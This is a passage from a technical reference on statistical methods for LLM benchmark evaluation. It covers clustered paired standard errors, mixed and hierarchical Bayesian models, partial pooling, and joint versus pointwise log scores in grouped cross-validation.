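The paper also claims that its model recovers Miller's paired clustered formula as the special case of two systems. For the score of a single system, the argument holds, because adding up the covariance σ_u² over all pairs of questions within clusters gives what Miller's triple sum gives on average. But the paired formula concerns differences. When both systems answer the same question, subtracting B's score from A's removes u_c and q_ic. With k clusters of equal size and n items in all,

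d_ic = (α_A − α_B) + (g_cA − g_cB) + (e_icA − e_icB)

Var(d̄) = 2σ_g² / k + 2σ_e² / n

Only the first term of the variance depends on the number of clusters, and it comes entirely from the interaction g_ca. A model without g_ca sets that term to zero and leaves 2σ_e² / n, the formula for independent items. The claim is therefore wrong for comparisons, even though the paper presents the model, which has a cluster term, as the right tool for clustered questions.

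The published numbers confirm this. The square root of 2 × 0.1265 / 1,497 is 0.0130, which matches the reported standard error, and the calculation does not use the number of subjects. Mandujano Reyes also tested whether the six systems differed at all, once with the full mixed model and once with an analysis of variance that ignored subjects. Both tests gave a statistic of 4.45 and the same p-value.

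In the example of 20 passages with five questions each, the paired differences had a variance of 0.25 and an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.3. The interaction accounts for 0.075 of the variance and the remainder for 0.175. The formula gives 0.075 / 20 + 0.175 / 100 = 0.0055, or a standard error of 7.4 points, the same as Miller's. A statistical model without the interaction would give 5.0 points.

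Even a weak interaction could matter on MMLU-Pro. The sample has about 107 questions per subject, so a ρ of 0.01 in the paired differences would double the variance and raise the standard error from 1.30 to about 1.87 points. The largest gap among the six systems, 5.3 points, would then have a p-value of about 0.004, and no pair would differ significantly after the Bonferroni correction. The larger standard error applies only to claims about subjects beyond these 14.

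### Adding the interaction

The remedy is to add another random term for each combination of cluster and system, which ecologists call a random slope. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* gives the example of a vitamin supplement whose effect on birds may differ between woodlands. The two AI systems correspond to the supplement and the control, and the passages correspond to the woodlands.

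According to *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013), distinguishing the interaction from noise requires several observations for each unit in each condition. A passage with five questions provides them, since each system answers all five. When each system answers a question only once, its particular trouble with that question stays in the residual, so the evaluator needs repeated attempts to separate the two.

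Some evaluations of AI systems already include such a term. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, has one for every combination of benchmark and model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the interaction between systems and benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the random variance. The share within one benchmark could be much smaller, because whole benchmarks differ more than passages do. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) gives all systems the same random effects for datasets and queries, but has none for how a particular system does on a particular dataset. Its random effects therefore cancel when systems are compared, as they do in the MMLU-Pro study.

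More complicated models are harder to fit. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* warns that leaving out random slopes produces false positives, but that including every possible one can reduce statistical power or prevent the fit from converging. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of coding agents, replaced mixed models with standard errors clustered by repository because the mixed models converged unreliably.

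A single σ_g² also assumes that the difference between two systems varies across clusters by the same amount for every pair. That was far from true in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, where one pair had a design effect of 31.5. One shared variance would make the error bar far too narrow for that pair and probably too wide for most others. Miller's formula is simpler and safer for comparing just two systems.

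### A Bayesian model for small benchmarks

Miller's formula is less reliable when there are few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, therefore propose a hierarchical Bayesian model. It is hierarchical because each cluster has its own accuracy, and these accuracies in turn vary around the system's overall accuracy θ. It is Bayesian because the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities, and updates it with the results. Writing θ_c for the accuracy on cluster c and y_ic for the mark on one item, the model is

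θ ~ Beta(1, 1), κ ~ Gamma(1, 1)

θ_c ~ Beta(κθ, κ(1 − θ))

y_ic ~ Bernoulli(θ_c)

The first line treats every value of the overall accuracy θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely before seeing the data. The number κ controls how close the clusters' accuracies are to θ, and the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1 / (1 + κ). To fit the model, a program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and κ from the prior and calculates the probability of the observed cluster scores given each pair. It then resamples the pairs in proportion to those probabilities. The middle 95% of the resampled values of θ form a credible interval, which contains the true accuracy with 95% probability if the model and prior are right.

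Bowyer and colleagues tested this on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 values of θ and, for each value, generated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often intervals with nominal confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% contained the true θ. They compared the Bayesian interval from the clustered model with intervals from the normal formula and the bootstrap, each with and without an allowance for clusters, and with two standard intervals for proportions that assume independent items. Only the Bayesian interval reached nominal coverage at every benchmark size.

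The test favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried data in which θ followed other distributions or was fixed at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, and coverage stayed close to nominal. But they did not vary the distribution of κ, and the prior on κ implies very strong clustering. Under this prior, ρ has a median of 0.59, a 90% chance of being above 0.3 and only about a one in 8,000 chance of being below 0.1. Yet ρ is roughly 0.1 for RACE-H and a few hundredths for SWE-bench Verified. On a small benchmark with weak clustering, the Bayesian interval would probably be too wide.

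The paper's remark that no frequentist method was readily available for such data now looks dated. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) adapted two standard intervals for proportions by replacing the number of items with the effective sample size and adjusting the degrees of freedom. Their coverage was approximately right. A bootstrap that resampled both groups and their members, with a few artificial observations added to stabilize it, did about as well. In one simulation with 20 groups, its nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% when it resampled only the groups.

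The clustered model also applies to only one system at a time. Bowyer and colleagues have a separate Bayesian model for paired comparisons, but it assumes independent items. To compare two systems on clustered items, an analyst would have to combine the two models and let each system have its own strengths on particular clusters.

### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model estimates a system's accuracy on each passage by combining the answers on that passage with the results from all the other passages. Statisticians call this partial pooling. With no pooling, a system that correctly answers a passage's only question would get an estimate of 100% for that passage, while complete pooling would give every passage the same estimate.

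Suppose that a system's overall accuracy is 60% and ρ = 0.3, so that κ = 2.33. In the model of Bowyer and colleagues, the estimate for a passage with y right answers to m questions is (y + κθ) / (m + κ), or (y + 1.4) / (m + 2.33):

| Right answers on the passage | Score on the passage alone | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 72% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 87% |
| 25 of 25 | 100% | 97% |
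| 0 of 5 | 0% | 19% |

One right answer is weak evidence, so the first estimate stays fairly close to the overall 60%. Twenty-five right answers are much stronger evidence, so the other passages have much less influence on the second estimate. Using the other passages makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can mislead on exceptional passages. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) found that the coverage of Bayesian intervals for a single group depends on the group's size and on how far the group's true value is from the centre of the prior.

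Partial pooling does not make the overall comparison of two systems more precise if all clusters are the same size, because it raises some passages' estimates and lowers others, and the changes cancel in the average. When sizes differ, a model that includes the interaction between system and passage also changes how much each passage counts. A passage with m questions gets a weight proportional to m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the intraclass correlation, because each further question on the same passage adds less information.

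For example, suppose that ten passages have nine questions each and ten have one, again 100 in all. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and ρ = 0.3 for the paired differences, the ordinary average over items has a standard error of 8.9 points. The model gives a long passage 2.6 times the weight of a short one instead of nine times, and the standard error falls to 8.3. This reweighting reduces the noise in the measured gap by about 7%, whereas correcting the error bar leaves the noise unchanged. The comparison is fair only if A's lead does not depend on passage length. If the lead is larger on long passages, the new weights change what the average estimates.

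### Larger hierarchies and log-odds

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bayesian approach to several levels. Its software, from the UK AI Security Institute, can give each system a general ability, a deviation from that ability in each domain (such as coding), and a further deviation in each subdomain. This lets one system be stronger at coding and another at reasoning, which the MMLU-Pro model did not allow. But the paper's example of this model has no term for difficulty shared across systems, so it loses some of the benefit of testing them on the same items.

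Luettgau and colleagues' main result on the form of the dependence comes from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. With about ten attempts at each task, the systems usually passed every time or failed every time. A binomial model fits such data badly because it allows only the variation expected from independent attempts. A beta-binomial model, which allows extra variation in the success probability as the model of Bowyer and colleagues does, had better predictive accuracy according to WAIC, which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, likewise found that a beta-binomial model fitted much better on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

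The mixed models in NIST's AI 800-3 use log-odds rather than percentage points, which suits answers marked right or wrong. With these models, Keller and colleagues obtained estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond that were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The models also separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question, which helps an evaluator decide whether to add more questions or more attempts at each one.

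On the log-odds scale, shared difficulty no longer cancels exactly from a gap in percentage points. If A's advantage over B is always 0.5 in log-odds, A leads by 12 points on passages where B gets half the questions right, but by only 2 points where B gets 95% right. The paired differences are therefore correlated within passages even though neither system has special strengths on particular passages.

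### Checking the assumptions

All these models can give a wrong error bar if the dependence differs from what they assume. The linear mixed model assumes that any two questions in the same cluster are equally correlated, whichever cluster they are in. Mandujano Reyes suggests comparing its results with Miller's formula, which does not need that assumption. This comparison would also reveal a missing interaction, provided the analyst uses the paired clustered error. The MMLU-Pro study instead used the paired error for independent items, which a model without the interaction will nearly always match.

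A variance estimate of zero is weak evidence that clustering is absent. When Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model to simulated answers with weak clustering, the software set both variance components to zero. A good fit also doesn't prove that shared sources cause the correlation. MATH-500 has no source labels, but Qiu predicted the extra variation on it fairly well by grouping problems by subject and difficulty.

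Another check is to measure the correlation between items that remains after the model has accounted for ability and difficulty. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) did this with Yen's Q3 and found that only about 1% of item pairs on the benchmark HellaSwag exceeded a common threshold. But a small overall percentage can be misleading. If 100 questions are split evenly across 20 passages, only 4% of pairs share a passage, so strong dependence within passages would barely affect an average over all pairs. The analyst should calculate the measure separately for pairs from the same source.

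For Bayesian models, Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting, to see whether it implies plausible scores. The prior in one of their own examples implies that accuracy in two domains will typically differ by only a few percentage points, but the system scored 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning. The data overrode the prior because each domain had over a thousand questions, but with 20 per domain the model would have pulled the two estimates much closer together. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem with a range of priors instead of one.

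Luettgau and colleagues also check that repeated runs of the fitting procedure agree, and they use WAIC to choose between statistical models. WAIC approximates the result of leaving out one observation at a time. In the GAIA data, an observation is one system's record on a task that other systems also attempted, so the comparison does not test how well the statistical models predict results on new tasks.

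## Holding out whole clusters and scoring them jointly

To measure how well a statistical model predicts results on new clusters, an analyst has to leave out whole clusters. WAIC, which Luettgau and colleagues used, does not measure this. The analyst must also decide how to score predictions for several held-out observations that depend on one another. Statisticians who work with time series and spatial data have studied both problems, but their dependent observations are neighbouring months or districts rather than questions on the same passage.

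### Why random splits flatter a statistical model

Suppose each value in a monthly series is 0.9 times the previous one, plus independent noise with variance 1. Forecasts from the series so far can achieve an error variance of 1 for the next month and 4.6 for the month ten steps ahead. Predicting a missing month in the middle of the record is easier, because the months on both sides are known, and the error variance falls to 0.55. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out each observation in turn, repeats this easier task for every month. A random tenfold split is only slightly harder, because about 81% of the held-out months still have both neighbours in the fitting data.

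Liu and Rue (2022), in *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models*, describe this as closer to interpolation than to prediction. In their simulated series with the same coefficient of 0.9, the leave-one-out score matched the score for forecasting about 0.4 steps ahead, although the shortest possible forecast is one step. They also discuss exam grades, where students belong to classes, classes to schools and schools to regions. Leaving out one student at a time tests predictions for a new student in a class whose other grades were used to fit the model. Testing predictions for a new class requires leaving out the whole class. With benchmarks, the analyst likewise chooses whether to test predictions for new questions on the same passages or for questions on new passages.

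Optimistic scores matter in a comparison mainly when they favour some candidates more than others. Adin, Krainski and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Automatic cross-validation in structured models*. They simulated 2,000 surface temperatures that followed the strength of solar radiation, which changed gradually. A linear model predicted temperature from a distorted measurement of the radiation, while an autoregressive model ignored the radiation and predicted each temperature from those around it in time. With leave-one-out, the autoregressive model had the better average log score, −0.349 against −0.376. When they also removed the nearest neighbours of each test point, the autoregressive model's score fell to −0.82, while the linear model's hardly changed, at −0.383.

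The linear model's forecasts were more accurate. Over 500 forecasts of 100 steps each, its average absolute error was 0.30, compared with 0.65 for the autoregressive model, whose forecasts return to the overall mean as they get further from the recent temperatures.

Adin and colleagues found the same pattern in spatial data when they modelled dowry deaths in the 70 districts of the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Leave-one-out gave nearly the same score to a statistical model that tied each district to its immediate neighbours (−3.604) and one that fitted a smooth surface to the whole state (−3.600). Removing groups of related districts favoured the smooth surface (−3.485 against −3.611), which also predicted better when they deleted the area around each district. However, the grouped score missed the benefit of adding three explanatory variables to the smooth-surface model. It ranked the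 model slightly higher without them, although they halved the relative prediction error, from 34% to 17%, when three rings of neighbours were missing.

### Splits for dependent data

For time series, the usual remedy is to leave out more than the observation being tested. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (Cooper, Simpson and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to do this. In h-block cross-validation, which Burman and colleagues introduced in 1994, the analyst still predicts one observation at a time but also removes the h observations on either side of it from the fitting data. These neighbours serve only as a buffer and are not scored. Burman and colleagues proposed making h a fixed fraction of the series, a cautious rule for when the reach of the dependence is unknown.

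Racine's hv-block method, published in 2000, also enlarges the test set. It holds out a block of 2v + 1 observations, made up of one observation and its v neighbours on each side, and then removes a buffer of h more on each side of the block. In a series of 100 observations with h = v = 3, a typical test set has seven observations and its buffer six, which leaves 87 for fitting. Racine argued that with enough data this method finds the right statistical model in a wider range of situations than h-block does, including when one candidate is a special case of another. A stricter alternative, leave-future-out cross-validation, uses only earlier observations for each prediction. It imitates real forecasting closely but leaves less data for fitting.

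With spatial data, the analyst can hold out a contiguous block of places and delete a buffer zone around it. Roberts and colleagues (2017) examined such splits for spatial and other structured data, and Cooper, Vehtari and Forbes (2025), in *Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models*, treat their block design as representative of common practice. The buffer serves the same purpose as in a time series, since cells on the edge of the block would otherwise have close neighbours in the fitting data.

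Some data have no obvious blocks, for example when they vary by month, district and disease at once. Liu and Rue therefore use a fitted model to build a group around each observation. If two normal variables have correlation r, knowing one reduces the variance of the other by a fraction r², so the absolute correlation measures how much one observation helps to predict another. Their procedure uses the fitted model to estimate every observation's absolute correlation with the observation being tested, ranks the observations by it, and removes those at the highest few levels of correlation. Liu and Rue recommend removing three levels.

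Adin and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations in five pairs. Both observations in a pair have the same correlation with the test point: 1 in the first pair, 0.9 in the second, 0.8 in the third, −0.1 in the fourth and 0 in the fifth. Observations with equal correlations count as one level, so removing the three highest levels removes the first six observations. In a simple model of students in classes, removing one level removes the test student's whole class.

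Liu and Rue applied the procedure to 127,224 records of dengue fever in Brazil. Most groups consisted of records from the same place in nearby months of the same year. Changing the split also changed which explanatory variables scored best, though by small margins. Leave-one-out favoured models that included access to water supply, and the grouped split favoured models that included the level of urbanization.

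The groups depend on the model that generates them, so an analyst has to use the same groups for every candidate. That model need not be the best forecaster. In the temperature example, it was the autoregressive model, which lost. Benchmarks with labelled sources don't need a model to generate groups, because each passage or repository is already a group.

### The split and the score are separate choices

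Liu and Rue remove a whole group but score only the observation at its centre. A grouped split therefore does not imply a joint score. The main combinations are these:

| Removed from the fitting data | What receives a log score | Method |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | That observation | Leave-one-out |
| A neighbourhood | Only the observation at its centre | h-block, automatic leave-group-out |
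| A whole block | Each observation in the block separately | Block cross-validation, pointwise scoring |
| A whole block | The block as a unit | Block cross-validation, joint scoring |

Let y_k be all the observations in block k, y_ki the i-th of them, and y_−k the data that remain for fitting when the analyst removes the block and any buffer. For a statistical model M, the two cross-validation sums are

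Pointwise: Σ_k Σ_i log p(y_ki | y_−k, M)

Joint: Σ_k log p(y_k | y_−k, M)

Both sums use the same splits and the same fitted models. They are equal if the observations in a block are independent under M given the fitting data, because the joint density is then the product of the separate densities. Otherwise, the pointwise sum depends on how well M predicts each observation on its own, and the joint sum also depends on how well M predicts the way they vary together.

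An example with two variables shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a statistical model predicts that both are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9. Two possible outcomes are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each value is one standard deviation from its mean and has a log score of −1.42, so the pointwise score is −2.84 for both outcomes.

To get the joint score, one can start with the first value, which again scores −1.42, and then predict the second value from the first. Given that the first value is 1, the second has a predicted mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A second value of 1 is close to this prediction and scores −0.11. A second value of −1 is more than four standard deviations away and scores −9.59. The totals are as follows:

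| Outcome | Pointwise score | Joint score, correlation 0.9 | Joint score, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −2.84 | −1.53 | −2.84 |
| (1, −1) | −2.84 | −11.01 | −2.84 |

If the rival model predicts the same means and variances but no correlation, the two models always get the same pointwise score. On the joint score, the correlated model does better by 1.3 after the outcome (1, 1) and worse by 8.2 after (1, −1).

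In a Bayesian model, the predicted correlation often comes from an unknown quantity that several observations share, such as the difficulty of a passage. Fitting the model yields many random draws of its unknown quantities. For the joint score, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of all the observations in a cluster within each draw, averages these products over the draws and takes the logarithm. For the pointwise score, the analyst averages each observation's probability over the draws, then takes the logarithms and adds them up. Averaging each observation separately loses the information that when one question is easy in a draw, the others are easy too.

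When the cluster is new, its own effect has to come from the predicted distribution of effects across clusters. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, write the joint density for this case as an integral. Let u be the effect of the held-out cluster c and θ everything that the clusters have in common:

p(y_c | y_−c) = ∫ [ ∫ Π_i p(y_ic | u, θ) p(u | θ) du ] p(θ | y_−c) dθ

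The inner integral averages over the new cluster's possible effects, and the outer one averages over the uncertainty about θ that remains given the other clusters. The logarithm of the result is one cluster's contribution to the joint sum.

### Joint scores for time series

Cooper, Simpson and colleagues tested whether the choice of score affects which statistical model wins. They simulated series from the process

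y_t = λ(0.75 y_{t−1} + 0.2 y_{t−2}) + β₁ + β₂ z_{2t} + β₃ z_{3t} + ε_t

Each value depends on the previous two, on two outside variables z₂ and z₃, and on noise with variance 1. λ controls how strongly each value depends on past values, from no dependence at λ = 0 to a highly persistent series at λ = 1. Both candidates contain an intercept and one past value, but only candidate A contains z₂. Neither is fully correct, since both omit z₃ and the second past value, but A is closer to the true process because z₂ affects the data. The coefficient of z₂ is 0.5 in the "hard" case and 2 in the "easy" case.

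For the hard case, Cooper and colleagues generated 500 datasets at each of three settings of λ. They divided each series into ten contiguous blocks and fully refitted both candidates each time they left a block out. They calculated the joint and pointwise sums from the same blocks. At λ = 0 the two sums performed about equally well. As λ rose, the pointwise score differences became much more variable and shifted in favour of the worse candidate, while the joint differences hardly changed.

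The exact error rates come from a simplified version in which the dependence on the past and the noise variance are fixed and only the other coefficients are unknown. Cooper and colleagues could then calculate the distribution of the score difference mathematically. For series of 100 observations in the hard case, they compared leave-one-out, which is always pointwise, with a jointly scored hv-block split (h = v = 3). The correlations in the first row follow from the formula for the process:

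| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between successive values | 0 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Wrong choices, pointwise | 4.1% | 1.8% | 10.1% | 93.9% |
| Wrong choices, joint | 5.9% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 14.8% |
| Standard deviation of score difference, pointwise | 1.98 | 2.38 | 2.78 | 2.37 |
| Standard deviation of score difference, joint | 1.91 | 1.92 | 1.88 | 1.54 |

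Joint scoring was much better under the strongest dependence, slightly better at λ = 0.75, and worse at the two lower settings. At λ = 0.5, pointwise scoring made less than a third as many mistakes as joint scoring, even though its standard deviation was 24% larger. Candidate A's average lead must therefore also have been larger under pointwise scoring.

Noise cannot explain the error rate of 93.9% either. If the pointwise score had been better for A on average and only noisy, it would have led to B being chosen at most about half the time. Cooper and colleagues also calculated the expected scores on new data, which cross-validation only estimates. Under the strongest dependence, the expected pointwise score was better for B in most datasets. An error here means choosing the candidate that is further from the true process as a whole, as measured by the expected joint score. An analyst who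 needed only a separate prediction for each value could have a reason to prefer B.

Leave-one-out and hv-block differ in both their splits and their scores, so the table alone does not show which difference matters. Cooper and colleagues tested this by keeping each multi-observation split and removing the correlations from the predicted distribution, which turns a joint score into a pointwise one. The error rate rose sharply under strong dependence and hardly changed when the observations were independent, so the score was responsible for much of the difference.

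In the easy case, neither method had a measurable error rate up to λ = 0.75. At λ = 1, the pointwise score led to the wrong choice 9.1% of the time, and the joint score almost never did.

Another experiment removed past values from both candidates, so neither could represent the dependence. The pointwise score then favored the wrong candidate 98.5% of the time, and the joint score 98.7%, when the dependence was strongest and the coefficient for z₂ was small. With the large coefficient, the rates were still 85.7% and 92.8%. Joint scoring does not help if the candidates predict the wrong joint distribution. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise checking each candidate for serious faults before comparing them.

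A block has to be long enough to show how successive values move together, but a longer block or a wider buffer leaves less data for fitting. The error rate therefore first fell and then rose as either one grew. Leave-future-out made more mistakes than comparable splits that also used later observations, because it fitted the candidates to less data.

### Joint scores for spatial data

Cooper, Vehtari and Forbes repeated the comparison on a 24-by-24 grid of cells. In their main simulations, the value in each cell was a dependence parameter φ times the average of its neighbours, plus the effects of explanatory variables and random noise. Neighbours are cells that share an edge. The blocks were squares with sides of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 cells, so the number of blocks fell from 576 to 9. A buffer one cell wide surrounded each block.

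To summarize the results, Cooper and colleagues used the Z ratio. Let Δ be the log score of the better candidate minus that of the worse one on a simulated dataset. Over many such datasets,

Z = mean of Δ / standard deviation of Δ

If Δ is roughly normally distributed, a Z ratio of 1 means that the worse candidate wins about 16% of the time, and a ratio of 2 means about 2%. The standard deviation of Δ alone would be a poor way to compare joint and pointwise scoring, because their scores are on different scales. Doubling every log score would double the standard deviation without changing which candidate is chosen.

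The first experiment concerned the choice of explanatory variables. Two variables affected the data, one with a coefficient of 1 and the other with 0.9. Candidate A contained the first and candidate B the second, so A was slightly better. Cooper and colleagues ran 1,000 replications for each of six values of φ from 0 to 0.99.

Neither the block size nor the score made much difference up to φ = 0.5, but both had a strong effect from φ = 0.75 upwards. With pointwise scoring, larger blocks led to more wrong choices, and the increase was steeper when dependence was stronger. Larger blocks moderately reduced wrong choices when scoring was joint. An analyst who held out blocks of strongly dependent data but kept the pointwise score could therefore do worse than by holding out single cells.

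Away from the edges of the grid, adjacent cells have a correlation of about 0.28 when φ = 0.5 and about 0.49 when φ = 0.75. Cells further apart are less correlated. An intraclass correlation of 0.75 would be a different and much stronger form of dependence, so the threshold does not transfer directly to benchmark clusters.

In the second experiment, the candidates agreed on the explanatory variables but disagreed about which cells were neighbours. The true process linked cells that share an edge, and the rival also linked cells that touch at a corner. When φ was 0, the data contained no information about the links, and both scores chose correctly in about half of the 500 replications. With any dependence, larger blocks improved the choice under either score, but joint scoring did better overall. At φ = 0.99, the accuracy of pointwise scoring dropped quickly. The joint score differences became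 more variable as the blocks grew, but their mean rose faster, so the Z ratio improved. Further simulations gave similar results when the wider set of links was the true one or when the candidates disagreed about how many steps away a neighbour could be.

The third experiment used a different family of models, in which the correlation between two cells depends on the distance d between them. The correlation was proportional to exp(−d/ℓ) in one candidate and to exp(−d²/2ℓ²) in the other, where ℓ sets how far the correlation reaches. The second candidate produces a much smoother surface. The data were simulated from each candidate in turn, with 1,200 replications. Joint scoring identified the true model more often than pointwise scoring whenever a block had more than one cell. The results were noisier than before, and in most cases accuracy fell again once the blocks became large. Across the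 simulations, splits into a dozen or a few dozen blocks worked well.

### Two sets of real data

With real data, nobody knows which candidate is better, and there is only one dataset. Cooper and colleagues therefore estimated the Z ratio in their two case studies from how the score difference varied between blocks.

The larger study covered five-year-olds who had missed scheduled vaccinations in 1,156 areas of Australia. It compared 15 candidate models, which differed in their explanatory variables, neighbour weights and form, in 105 pairs. The split had 12 blocks with a buffer. Dependence was strong, with φ estimated at 0.86 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.89). The joint score gave the larger estimated Z ratio in all but a few comparisons.

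This agrees with the simulations, but it is weaker evidence than 105 independent comparisons would be, because all the comparisons use the same data and the same 15 candidates. A standard deviation estimated from 12 blocks is also uncertain by about a fifth. Finally, a larger ratio means that the score separated two candidates more clearly, which is useful only if the better candidate ranked higher.

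According to the paper, the same candidate, an autoregression with all the explanatory variables, came first on both scores. The paper's table of score differences doesn't fit this. In the table, that candidate beats all 14 others on one kind of score, but some of the others score well above it on the other kind. If the table is right, the two scores ranked different models first, and there is no way to tell from the data which score was correct.

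The smaller study concerned lung cancer in the 67 counties of Pennsylvania in 2002. The estimate of φ was 0.58, so the simulations would suggest little difference between the scores. The joint and pointwise results were indeed very similar, and neither score had consistently larger Z ratios. Under both scores, the best model was an autoregression without the smoking rate or any other explanatory variable.

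### When pointwise scoring is enough

The two papers show that joint scoring can raise the Z ratio and the share of correct choices when the held-out observations depend strongly on each other, the candidates are close, and each candidate supplies a computable joint density. How the gain arises is a separate matter, which concerns what a statistical model predicts about the dependence.

Closeness matters because a score can help only if the choice is neither obvious nor hopeless. In the easy time-series case, at λ = 0.75, the standard deviation was 8.3 for the pointwise difference and 5.4 for the joint difference, but both scores favoured the correct model almost every time. At the other extreme, when φ was 0, no score could identify the right neighbours. Cooper, Vehtari and Forbes say their results apply to the cases in between, where a moderate gain in statistical power can change the outcome.

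Joint scoring requires a joint density, which some popular methods do not provide. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, usually does not specify how errors at neighbouring places vary together, so an analyst cannot easily score a whole block jointly. A grouped split does not need a joint density. *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation*, for example, leaves out neighbourhoods to deal with short-range correlation that the statistical model omits.

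The evidence is also limited to the log score, and the simulations used only normally distributed data. The spatial study compared only models that included spatial dependence, so it did not test how joint scoring ranks such a model against one without it.

For time series, Cooper, Simpson and colleagues recommend starting with a pointwise score, the simpler method, if the measured dependence is not very strong, and relying on it if one candidate is clearly better. If dependence is strong or the result is unclear, they recommend switching to a joint score. They add that a joint score over several observations may be the better way to choose a model even when the model will be used to predict one value at a time. This advice assumes that a model closer to the whole process will also be more useful for single predictions, and their own results under the strongest dependence give some reason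 to check that assumption.

Their main argument for starting with pointwise scoring is that it takes less computation. Analysts can use importance sampling to approximate leave-one-out scores from a single fit, giving more weight to the random draws that fit the omitted observation poorly. Removing a whole cluster can change the fitted model too much for this to work. In *Leave-one-group-out CV*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, a user asks whether they can add up the log-likelihoods within each group and apply the usual approximation. The reply is that this is correct in theory but may fail in practice, and that a standard diagnostic will show when it does.

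Riha and colleagues traced much of the failure to the held-out cluster's effect. A fit to all the data estimates that effect partly from the cluster's own observations, whereas a new cluster's effect could take any value that is plausible given the other clusters. Averaging over the possible effects first, as in the inner integral above, made the approximation much more reliable.

They compared 11 ways to estimate the joint score. Replacing the inner integral with a normal approximation often took the least computation but could be biased. Bridge sampling, which uses additional random draws to estimate the integral, was more accurate but took more computation. Numerical quadrature evaluates the integrand at a grid of points, and the amount of computation depends on how many separate effects each cluster has. With five points per effect, one effect needs five evaluations for each draw, but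 seven effects need 78,125.

Even refitting the model without each cluster in turn could give an unreliable score if the average over the cluster's possible effects was crude.

A benchmark with one difficulty effect per passage would be at the low end of this range of computation. A similar case study from the same project, presented on a poster by Jedhoff, Riha and colleagues, uses a questionnaire in which 316 people each answered 24 items about verbal aggression. Each person's answers formed a group. For a model with three effects per person, simple random sampling of those effects was accurate and took less computation than any of the alternatives.

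## When a joint score separates two statistical models better

The candidates in the simulations differ in several ways at once, so the results don't isolate the source of the gain from joint scoring. A case simple enough to solve by hand makes the source clearer. The calculation is original to this reference, but it agrees with published results on regression and classification.

Suppose two statistical models predict the exam marks, in standard deviations, of five pupils in a class. The pupils share a teacher, so the unpredictable parts of any two marks have correlation ρ. Both models include this correlation and differ only in their expected marks. Model A's expected marks are correct. Model B wrongly adds one standard deviation to the expected mark of any pupil who had private tuition, as one of the five did.

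### The two Z ratios

In general, suppose a held-out cluster has m observations whose covariance matrix Σ has ones on the diagonal and ρ everywhere else. Let e be the list of A's prediction errors, which have mean zero and covariance Σ, and let δ be B's predicted means minus A's. B's errors are then e − δ. In the tuition example, δ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The log density of a normal distribution is minus half a quadratic expression in the errors, plus a constant that is the same for both models. The quadratic expression is e′e, the sum of the squared errors, for pointwise scoring and e′Σ⁻¹e for joint scoring. Subtracting B's score from A's gives

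Pointwise: Δ = ½δ′δ − δ′e

Joint: Δ = ½δ′Σ⁻¹δ − δ′Σ⁻¹e

Since e averages zero, the first term on each line is the mean of the score difference. The variance comes from the second term. It is δ′Σδ for the pointwise difference and δ′Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹δ, which simplifies to δ′Σ⁻¹δ, for the joint one. Dividing each mean by its standard deviation gives the Z ratios for one cluster:

Z (pointwise) = ½ δ′δ / √(δ′Σδ)

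Z (joint) = ½ √(δ′Σ⁻¹δ)

With k such clusters, both ratios are √k times as large. So if joint scoring doubles the squared Z ratio, pointwise scoring needs twice as many clusters to make as few mistakes.

In the tuition example with ρ = 0.5, both models predict the same marks for four pupils, so the pointwise scores for those pupils cancel. On the remaining mark, the predictions differ by 1 and the noise has variance 1, so Z = 0.5. The joint score also uses the other four marks, because they show whether the whole class did better or worse than expected. The best prediction of the tutored pupil's error is 0.8 times the average error of the other four. Using it reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.6 and raises Z to 0.65. With ten classes of this kind, the wrong model would score better 5.7% of the time under pointwise scoring and 2.1% of the time under joint scoring. Pointwise scoring would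 need about 17 classes to match the lower error rate.

The same problem occurs in classification, where a rule uses several measurements to decide which of two groups a case belongs to. In *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*, Fan, Feng and Tong (2010) compared a rule that uses the correlations between measurements with one that ignores them. The error rates of the two rules depend on these same Z ratios. They point out that a measurement with the same mean in both groups can still help. If it has correlation ρ with a useful measurement, including it multiplies the squared Z ratio by 1 / (1 − ρ²).

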